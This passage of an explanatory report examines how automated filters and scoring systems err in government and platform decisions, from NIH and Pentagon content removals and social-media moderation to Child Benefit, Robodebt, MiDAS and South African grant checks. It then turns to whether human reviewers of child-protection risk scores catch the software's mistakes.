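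A lower court had found the filter reasonable even though it blocked both too much and too little, according to MediaPost's *Animal Rights Activists Lose Fight With NIH Over Social Media Comments*. The appeal court disagreed, partly because NIH had never defined "off-topic", even for its own moderators. It also contrasted NIH with the libraries in the 2003 case, whose readers could ask for a page to be unblocked. NIH did not restore relevant comments by hand, switch off the filter for posts about animals, or routinely review its keyword lists. The court did not decide whether the choice of keywords discriminated against the campaigners' views, though it noted that blocking words like "torture" and "cruel" would mostly affect critics.

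Hardly anyone could have asked NIH to restore a comment, because the platforms did not usually tell people that a filter had hidden what they wrote. On Facebook, the writer and the writer's friends could still see the hidden comment. NIH removed "PETA" and a few slogans from its lists about three months after the lawsuit began, but the court did not rule against the rest until July 2024, by which time the conversations under the original posts were years old.

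### The Pentagon's list

On 26 February 2025 the Pentagon ordered the armed forces to remove material promoting diversity, equity and inclusion from their websites within a week. Any service that could not finish in time was to take down, at least temporarily, everything it had published during the Biden administration. Copp, Baldor and Vineys obtained a database of more than 26,000 images that the services had marked for removal, and reported on it in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (2025).

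Most of the images showed women or members of minorities, the groups the order targeted. Others seemed to be listed because of a word. Besides the Enola Gay, the list included service members with the surname Gay and several photographs of a dredging project in California, apparently because an engineer in them was called Gay. It also included a picture of biologists recording the weight, size and gender of fish.

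People were involved in this process, but they had little time to exercise judgement. The Marine Corps had one civilian employee available for the work, and he or she had identified at least 10,000 images. Spending one minute on each would take about 167 hours, nearly every hour of the week between the order and the deadline. Employees were also under pressure to remove too much, since a service that did not finish would have to hide far more.

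Copp and colleagues found that some of the listed images had already been removed but others were still online, so a wrong flag did not always lead to a wrong removal. A Pentagon spokesman said that if a service removed something outside the scope of the order, the department would instruct it accordingly. But officials had often saved only screenshots of the pages, and one said that restoring the originals would be difficult. In the quickest known correction, the Air Force withdrew training courses that included videos of the Tuskegee Airmen, the first Black military pilots in the United States, but soon put them back after a complaint from the White House.

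## What happened when social media platforms relied more on software?

Since 2020, the big platforms have let software decide more cases by itself, at first because the pandemic sent moderators home and later by choice. In December 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed millions of posts a day. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes.

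### From upload to appeal

Meta first checks new posts against databases it calls "banks". *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation, explains how they work. A moderator finds an image that breaks a rule, and for some rules a second moderator has to agree. Software then turns the image into a hash and stores it in a bank for that rule. When a matching image appears, the software can delete it, cover it with a warning or, if the bank is for approved images, leave it alone. The software can also search old posts, so people may lose a picture long after posting it.

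Classifiers assess posts that don't match any known content. On Bluesky, a commercial classifier gives each image scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred features, such as blood or sexual activity. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* explains that Bluesky's own program then applies fixed rules to some of these scores. In the published version of the code, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces a "self-harm" label, which by default puts a warning on the post. Bluesky's software typically labels pornography within seconds, whereas the "rude" label, which moderators apply by hand, typically took more than eight days.

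YouTube normally sends the videos its classifiers flag to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. Meta's software removes some posts by itself, but better software can send more of the doubtful ones to a person. For example, a classifier trained to find nudity removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, although the image had the words "breast cancer" at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its software handles text in images. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send moderators 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed.

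The last step is the appeal, which on YouTube goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Facebook users can give a reason when they appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and 80 percent of the users gave a reason. Of those who gave a reason, a third said the post was a joke and a fifth said they were raising awareness.

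However, an appeal doesn't always reach a person. During the Israel-Gaza war in 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds for removing posts from the region, so its software removed some that were only slightly likely to break the rules. One was a video of a strike in Gaza. The software also rejected the user's appeal, and both decisions were based on a classifier's score.

### YouTube without its reviewers

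In March 2020 YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review, because the pandemic was keeping reviewers away from their offices. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that removing only as many videos as the remaining staff could check would have left more harmful ones online. The company therefore let the software remove more and accepted that some of the videos would be harmless.

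BBC News' *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020) and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* give the main figures YouTube published.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | more than 11 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
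| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |

Users appealed slightly less than 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but reviewers agreed with them twice as often in the second. We would expect this if the software was removing a larger share of harmless videos. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules. By September YouTube had gone back to using more human moderators, according to the newspaper's report, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020).

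This is probably the closest thing to an experiment in removing human reviewers, but several other things changed at the same time. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. With a stricter threshold and equally few reviewers, it would have removed less. People were also using social media much more, according to the digital rights group EFF (2026), so there may have been more to moderate. YouTube put extra resources into appeals. It also stopped issuing most strikes (penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel) for removals that nobody had reviewed, which gave people less reason to appeal. Earlier quarters are a poor comparison because YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

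Facebook also sent its reviewers home that March, but in some areas it then removed less. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and self-injury, and that with fewer reviewers it acted on fewer of these posts. The number fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in a quarter. But it had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), so a shortage of reviewers can't explain the whole decline. Over the same quarter, the number of hate speech items Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, because it had expanded its software in several languages. Losing reviewers can therefore lead to too many removals or too few, depending on how much the company lets its software do without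 human review.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The 50 percent success rate applies only to appeals, and nobody appealed against most of YouTube's removals. Reviewers found 161,000 mistakes and reinstated those videos, about 1.4 percent of all those removed. If half of all removals had been wrong, there would have been more than 5.5 million mistakes. We can't determine from the appeals alone where the true number lies between these two figures.

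The share of appeals that succeed can differ from the overall error rate because users choose whether to appeal. A spammer who loses one video out of thousands has little reason to appeal, which raises the success rate. But if appealing is easy, people who knowingly broke the rules may appeal anyway, which lowers it.

Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them harmless, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The first platform makes appeals difficult, so only 200 wronged users and 50 rule-breakers appeal, and 80 percent of appeals succeed. The second lets users appeal with one click, so 400 wronged users and 1,600 rule-breakers appeal, and 20 percent succeed. Both platforms have the same error rate, but the second corrects twice as many mistakes despite its lower appeal success rate.

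In a later quarter YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos. About 15 percent of appeals succeeded, compared with 50 percent in 2020. The software may well have improved, but users also appealed about 5 percent of removals, up from 3 percent, so the two success rates come from different groups of people. A fall in appeals can also be misleading. Facebook received far fewer in the spring of 2020 because it could not always offer them.

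Users in the European Union can also take a platform's decision to an independent dispute settlement body. The share of cases they win there is an even weaker guide to how accurate the platform's decisions are overall, because few people pursue a removed post that far.

A random sample of removals gives a better estimate. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company has staff recheck such a sample, sometimes with two people judging each post and a third settling disagreements. The result still depends on how employees interpret Meta's rules. Outsiders can check a sample on Bluesky because it publishes its labels. In the Bluesky audit, researchers agreed with 90 percent of labels in the categories that the service mostly applies automatically, but only 76 percent in those that involve more human judgement. The people were dealing with vaguer categories, such as "rude", so the difference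 doesn't show that the software had better judgement.

### One wrong entry in a bank

In September 2020, when many Colombians were protesting over a police killing, a Facebook user there posted a cartoon of the national police crest that showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an entry in an image bank meant for content related to criminal organisations. A human reviewer had added that entry by mistake, despite a requirement that a second reviewer agree.

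The software also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210. The person whose case reached the Oversight Board was one of the five who lost. Meta had rejected that appeal because it said the cartoon broke a different rule, against incitement to violence, but it later accepted that both the removal and the rejection were wrong. Since the cartoon broke no rule, all 215 appeals should have succeeded.

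Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could cause more removals. The appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had taken the image out. Meta removed it from the bank and restored the remaining posts only after the Board took up the case. Meta told the Board how many posts the software had removed but did not allow the Board to publish the number.

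Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, described an "appeals circuit breaker" that the company expected more of its teams to adopt. After a small number of successful appeals over the same material, the software stops acting on it until someone has reviewed it again. This is a good use of appeals, because several successful appeals over one image are strong evidence of a mistake, even though a success rate for the whole platform is hard to interpret. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates could confuse people without more context.

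### Twitch's chat filter

Moderators have even less time on Twitch, where viewers chat during live videos. Channel owners can turn on AutoMod, a filter that picks out suspect messages and shows them to the channel's moderators. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested AutoMod by sending more than 107,000 comments from four research collections to channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful messages. It missed 93 and 94 percent of those in the two collections where the hate speech mostly avoids slurs.

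To find out what triggered AutoMod, the researchers took 110 offensive messages it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Because it relied on particular words, it was also easy to evade. Some small spelling changes to offensive phrases cut the share it caught from 100 percent to 4 percent.

AutoMod blocked 16 percent of the harmless messages, so a hateful message was only slightly more likely to be blocked than a harmless one. The share of harmless messages blocked was 2 or 3 percent in two of the collections, 9 percent in another and 41 percent in the last, whose messages were written to fool classifiers. Ordinary chat probably contains fewer such messages, so a typical channel would lose less than 16 percent of its harmless messages.

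Twitch's rules allow people to use some sensitive words in an empowering way. To test whether AutoMod, Twitch's automated filter, allows harmless uses, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had a language model write harmless sentences around them, some of them educational. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5 percent at its strictest. A streamer could allow the phrases, but that would also let through abusive messages that use them. General-purpose language models given Twitch's guidelines were better than AutoMod at separating hateful messages from harmless ones.

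### Meta since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely more on users to report less serious violations and would look for them less actively itself. It raised the thresholds for removal, switched off some of the systems that made the most mistakes and sometimes required more than one layer of review. It had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March and cut them by more than 75 percent by the middle of the year, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

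But a platform that removes much less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better, as Social Media Today points out. A fairer test is precision, the share of removals that were correct. The estimate for December 2024, which left out large spam attacks, implied a precision of between 80 and 90 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Accuracy therefore seems to have improved, but by much less than the fall in the number of mistakes in the United States suggests.

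Facebook users saw more violent and graphic content. Meta estimates that content breaking its rule on such material made up 0.06–0.07 percent of views at the end of 2024, about 0.09 percent in early 2025, and 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The first rise was partly due to Meta's efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events, and it also changed how staff label the samples used for the estimate, so we can't blame the whole increase on the new policy.

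Meta is also replacing many of its human reviewers with language models. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors but still have people handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account closures, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The models had already taken over half of all requests for human review when heise online published *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta planned for the models to do 90 percent of the work on some types of content by the end of the year.

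Meta says that in its tests the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the models often remove harmless posts and miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Both accounts could be true, because the models could do better on average but worse in some languages. The models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, so they may repeat some of the reviewers' mistakes.

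### Why platforms can't simply go back

Moderators have to look at horrific material, often for little pay and with serious harm to their mental health. EFF is critical of automated moderation but sees sparing moderators this work as its main benefit. It also notes that the people hired to train the software see similar material. Meta plans to use AI for repetitive reviews of graphic content, according to RTÉ. That seems a sensible place to start, at least for images that clearly break the rules.

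There is also far too much for people to read. Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items in the third quarter of 2025. Checking just 100 billion of them at ten seconds each would take more than half a million people working full-time for the whole quarter. Bluesky is much smaller, but its moderators also see little beyond what users report or software flags. In the audit's random sample of 1,000 posts, Bluesky had missed all 17 unsafe posts of the kinds its moderators usually label by hand. Despite its criticisms, the Oversight Board accepts that platforms need automation to find harmful posts.

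But a platform can use software to find posts and still have people check them before they are removed. Meta removed less than 1 percent of what users produced that quarter. At the same ten seconds each, checking only those items would take less than a hundredth of the labour of reading everything, although the doubtful ones would need longer.

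## What happened when benefit agencies acted on automated flags before checking them?

Like platforms, benefit agencies sometimes act on a flag first and correct mistakes later, which can leave claimants without money they need that week. Agencies in Britain, Michigan, Australia and South Africa have done this, mostly after comparing claims with records collected for another purpose.

### Flight records and Child Benefit

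HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents normally have to live in the UK to receive it, but once HMRC has accepted a claim for a newborn, it may not contact the family again until the child is 16. It therefore relied on parents to report moving abroad, and some did not. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find those who had not, using Home Office air passenger records.

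Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so these records include people who cancelled or missed the flight. In the data, people who flew out and came home by ferry or train also appeared never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could be used to start an enquiry but not to settle where anybody lived.

HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office found 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Before contacting any of them, experienced staff searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for evidence that they were still working in Britain. This check ruled out 12 percent of them, and simpler checks ruled out another 2 percent. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 people and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61 percent of them ineligible.

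The payroll check required some judgement about, for example, gaps in a claimant's wages and whether payments came from a pension or an international employer. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the national rollout in August 2025, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, decided that the check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Staff had agreed on this change at a workshop in May. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole.

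By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments at the start of each one. It told the National Audit Office that this was not automated decision-making, because an employee made each decision to suspend. But without the payroll check, the employee had little evidence besides the travel match.

The people who lost their payments included parents who had cancelled a holiday or had come home by train. About 800 lived in Northern Ireland, where people commonly fly out from a local airport and return through Ireland across the land border. In some cases the child had not been born when the supposed absence took place.

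HMRC gave claimants a month to prove that they lived in the UK. It sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) a 14-page letter with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. HMRC had written the longer version to identify people who could still claim from abroad under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent it to all these travellers and never tested it. The letter also asked for bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a summary of medical records and tickets for the return journey, though a parent who had cancelled the trip would not have made one.

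| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The delay in checking can't alone explain the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because HMRC brought back a version of the missing check in late October and both percentages count the people it cleared. Other changes may have contributed. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC also started to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without any documents, and it thinks this explains the difference. The National Audit Office agrees that the telephone option probably lowered the standard of proof. The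 new payroll check was also less thorough than the old one and tended to favour the claimant.

The delay did affect who lost money in the meantime. In the pilot, HMRC kept paying the 527 people whom the check cleared, but in the rollout it stopped paying 5,327 such people and had to reinstate them. Altogether, it eventually cleared 59 percent of those whose payments it had suspended (14,156 people), compared with 39 percent in the pilot.

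Other published figures are lower. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* gives HMRC's early count of about 3,600 eligible claimants, from the end of October 2025. The National Audit Office press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives "over 8000", which seems to leave out the people cleared by the payroll check.

HMRC realised something was wrong in mid-October, when more claimants began to call. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen, so HMRC could not have spotted the problem from them. Within two to four weeks HMRC had stopped opening enquiries, apologised and begun to reinstate payments. It had settled 76 percent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December, but it could not tell the auditors how long people had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid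 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to automatically accuse people of fraud and impose penalties. The state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and its auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. When claimants challenged the fraud findings, their lawyers discovered that the state could not produce supporting evidence.

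The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its old cases. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The software alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those findings. The other 22,589 had also gone to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 percent of them.

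Many accounts say instead that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time. Carr takes this figure from a January 2017 newspaper article, published seven months before the agency finished its review. In January it had reviewed only a first batch of more than 20,000 computer-only cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If these were part of the final 40,195, the agency must have reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

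The gap between 85 and 44 percent could come from adding an investigator or from the choice of cases. If the agency referred the cases with the best evidence, those findings would have held up better even if the investigators had done nothing. The figures cover only people who received a penalty, so they leave out anyone whom an investigator cleared at the time. They also exclude 4,955 cases settled on appeal. To measure the investigators' effect, the agency would have had to send them a random selection of flagged cases. Still, investigators let through about 9,900 findings that the agency later withdrew.

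One reason is that the agency's own method was wrong. Halfway through its review of cases in which staff had some involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that 72 percent of the reversals involved averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. His employer reports wages of $6,500, which averages $500 a week over the 13-week quarter, so he appears to have worked while claiming benefits. An investigator who used the same average would have made the same mistake as the software. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

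Other reversals depended on information about the individual. In 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 percent, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still been overpaid, but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records can reveal an overpayment, but deciding whether somebody lied or misunderstood a form takes contextual judgement. Some people who had committed fraud probably had their findings reversed too, because the agency reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

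Carr describes claimants who had done nothing wrong but lost part of their wages, their tax refunds or their homes, and some who went bankrupt. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. About 3,000 people received a further $20 million in a settlement that a court approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped.

### Robodebt

Australia used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019 its welfare agency, Centrelink, demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Centrelink had long compared the earnings that people reported each fortnight with annual totals from the tax office. Before Robodebt, its staff investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, Centrelink told people to explain the discrepancies themselves, usually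 through a website. If they did not respond or no longer had the payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Averaging income over the year gives the wrong result for students with summer jobs, casual workers and anyone who finds or loses a job during the year, and Centrelink has many such clients. It works for people who earn the same amount all year, but they are the least likely to need benefits for part of it.

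The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The law based benefits on what a person had earned in each fortnight, which the scheme's annual averages did not show. Government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The Commission also criticised the removal of human checks and the decision to make recipients find evidence that the department could have requested from employers. Removing the checks allowed the scheme to expand. Staff had handled about 20,000 reviews a year, but the automated system was soon starting as many as 20,000 a week.

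The Australian government stopped relying on income averages alone in November 2019, and the following year it promised to refund about A$720 million. The Michigan cases suggest that having an employee approve each debt would not have been enough to prevent the mistakes. The old checks were better because staff could obtain the payslips.

### South Africa's bank checks

In South Africa, software checks every application for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults with little or no income. The government introduced the grant in May 2020. Under rules from April 2022, people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares applicants with government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks their banks how much money they have received. SASSA refuses anyone who has received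 more than R624 in a month.

When the new rules came in, approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The checks can't explain the whole drop, because applications also fell by almost half and the same rules lowered the income limit, which the government later raised again. But a research unit had already estimated in 2021 that SASSA rejected about 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people because of outdated employment data. These may have been nearly all the people it rejected at the time.

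The estimate appears in the High Court of South Africa's ruling in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a case brought by a think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People remained on them after their job or student grant had ended, and the government expected applicants to get the records corrected. Judge Twala called this expectation "absurd" because the databases belong to the government.

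The bank check had a different fault, because it counted every deposit as income. Daily Maverick's examples of deposits that were not income are loans, contributions to savings clubs and money received for someone who has no bank account. Such deposits are common among people who rely on help from relatives and neighbours, so the check was particularly likely to be wrong about the people the grant was for.

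Rejected applicants could appeal online to a tribunal, but they could not submit anything that was not in the original application, such as a new document showing that a deposit was a loan. Campaigners say that 99 percent of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Because of the restriction on new evidence, that figure does not show that the original decisions were right. The government conceded during the case that the appeal process was too narrow.

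Twala ruled in January 2025 that both checks were unconstitutional. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to allow new evidence on appeal. He accepted that a grant this large needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government was using these checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The National Treasury denied that this was the purpose. It called the bank check the most reliable proof of income available and argued that without one, the state would in effect have to pay everybody. This concern has some merit, since the ruling would leave SASSA with little more than applicants' own statements about their income.

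None of these changes has taken effect, because the government appealed. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government's lawyers acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal and have the records corrected. About 15 million people are on the system, and the lawyers warned that requiring human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis". The judges reserved their decision. *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* (allAfrica) reports that the government says it cannot finalise a planned policy on basic income support until they rule.

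The warning is reasonable if officials would have to handle every case. Spending five minutes a month on each of 15 million people would take about 7,800 full-time staff. But software could approve straightforward applications, and officials could review only the refusals that applicants dispute. This would be far less work, though still a great deal if millions of people disputed their refusals.

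### Who has to prove what

In all four countries, software found a mismatch between records, and the agency treated it as a sign that the claimant was ineligible or dishonest. The claimant then had to prove otherwise, usually after the agency had stopped the money or demanded a repayment. Often, no official with the power to correct the mistake looked at the case properly until this stage, if at all. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal followed a similar course.

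It makes sense to ask claimants for an explanation. Only the parents may know that they cancelled a flight because a child was ill, and a phone call might settle the matter. But the agencies also asked people for facts that the state already had or could easily get. HMRC had payroll records, the South African government owned the faulty databases, and Centrelink could require payslips from employers. A former waiter may find it much harder to get five-year-old payslips from a café that has closed.

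When claimants didn't reply, HMRC ended their payments, and Robodebt's software used their average income. A mother may not reply because she has moved abroad and knows she is no longer eligible, or because she has moved within the UK and never received the letter. HMRC ended payments either way, so its total of 9,010 ineligible claimants may include some eligible people who missed the letter or gave up on the form. By April 2026, it had reopened 507 other cases that it had first judged ineligible, because the claimants asked it to reconsider.

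Suspending payments first helps an agency because it removes an ineligible claimant's reason to delay the check. But an honest claimant has to manage without the money while collecting evidence. Flagged claimants for Universal Credit advances typically wait a day, whereas some eligible families in the Child Benefit scheme waited for months.

### What data matching finds

The agencies were looking for real losses. Fraud and error cost British taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion a year, according to a parliamentary committee's report of March 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the government to make more use of data analysis, which ministers think could save up to £6 billion a year. The BBC reported that Meg Hillier, the chair of another committee, called HMRC "cavalier" over Child Benefit but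 said it was right to look for new ways to fight fraud.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It fell short partly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. Based on the pilot, it had predicted savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent, when the government usually expects at least £3. HMRC also argued that the alternative was to make every family confirm its eligibility from time to time, while data matching would trouble less than 1 percent of them.

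These are good reasons to match the data, but they don't justify stopping payments before checking. The benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child. Paying the 9,010 ineligible claimants for four more weeks would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two. That is a small price, compared with savings of £60 million, for giving 14,156 eligible people time to reply.

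HMRC now gives claimants a month to respond before it suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start of the process and added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data. It also excluded cases in which the child was born after the absence, and Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland. The first form has 15 questions, and HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. At first, a separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

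The new process has made the scheme much slower. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week and raised the number to 100 in late April, compared with more than 5,000 in the busiest week of 2025. Its five-year savings estimate assumes it will find about 75,000 ineligible claims, or nearly 290 a week. At 100 enquiries a week, it would fall far short even if every person it investigated were ineligible. HMRC still expects to make most of the savings, and plans to bring in experienced officers and open more cases as it gains confidence in the new process.

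## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Testing whether reviewers correct a filter is hard because nobody knows which flags are wrong until someone has looked into them. The best field evidence comes from child protection agencies in the United States. Some have let researchers randomize when staff could see a software score, and one discovered that its software had been showing wrong scores. Staff often disregarded the wrong scores, and in two trials children seemed to do better when staff could see a score. The evidence from courts is less encouraging.

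### How a screening score works

When a teacher or doctor reports suspected child abuse, the agency's staff decide whether to send an investigator. They usually have only the caller's account and any records on the family. If they leave the family alone, a child may stay in danger, but a needless investigation is intrusive and can stigmatise the parents. American agencies investigate about half of all reports.

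Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The program uses public agencies' records on the family, not the call itself. For each child, the original version estimated how likely the county was to remove the child from home and how likely somebody was to report the child again. It turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score for any child in the report. Later versions dropped the prediction of further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's Department of Human Services.

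A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation. Despite the name, staff could still close the case if a supervisor approved.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

After the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the program calculated some scores as if part of the family's history did not exist. The county later found and disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated each score correctly and compared it with the one staff had seen. If staff were simply following the displayed score, they would have treated cases with the same score alike, whether or not it was right.

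Staff did not rely only on the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. The investigations of underestimated cases seem to have been justified, since more than half led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations. Some cases should have carried the mandatory label but had a displayed removal score more than 12 points too low. Staff were as likely to investigate these as cases that carried the label.

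This matters because the tool did influence staff. Before its launch, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and 71 percent afterwards.

Staff apparently corrected individual scores without realising that the software was faulty. They saw a number with no explanation, so they could not tell from the screen that some history was missing. But they knew what the caller had said and could open the family's records, where the history was correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this may have helped, and they wonder whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

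Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reanalysed the data more cautiously in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and found that the fault had not affected families at random. Families whose scores were too low tended to be at higher risk than other families with the same correct score. Staff must still have been using other information to identify them, but they may have been responding to obvious signs of danger in the call, which is easier than noticing a subtle mistake.

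There is much less evidence about scores that were too high. In the first analysis, staff investigated 66 percent of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that displayed it wrongly, which suggests that they recognised some of the false alarms. But the second analysis contained only 41 wrongly labelled cases, too few to measure this difference reliably, and it found hints of the opposite. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a case if it wrongly carried the label, and those investigations less often led to services.

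That pattern would fit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A simpler explanation is that employees had to persuade a supervisor to close a labelled case, so a busy employee might have opened an investigation to avoid the trouble, even without trusting the score.

The study is therefore most reassuring about false negatives. Allegheny's staff consider every report, so they can catch one that the software scores too low. An official who receives only flagged benefit claims can't catch the claims the software misses, and we can infer little from the 41 wrongly labelled cases about how well that official would do.

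### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county for 17 months from November 2020. Its score predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Grimon and Mills randomly chose the households for which staff could see a score, and followed 4,681 children. Teams of about five people heard each report read aloud, looked up the score if they had access to it, and talked until they agreed on what to do. Staff recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

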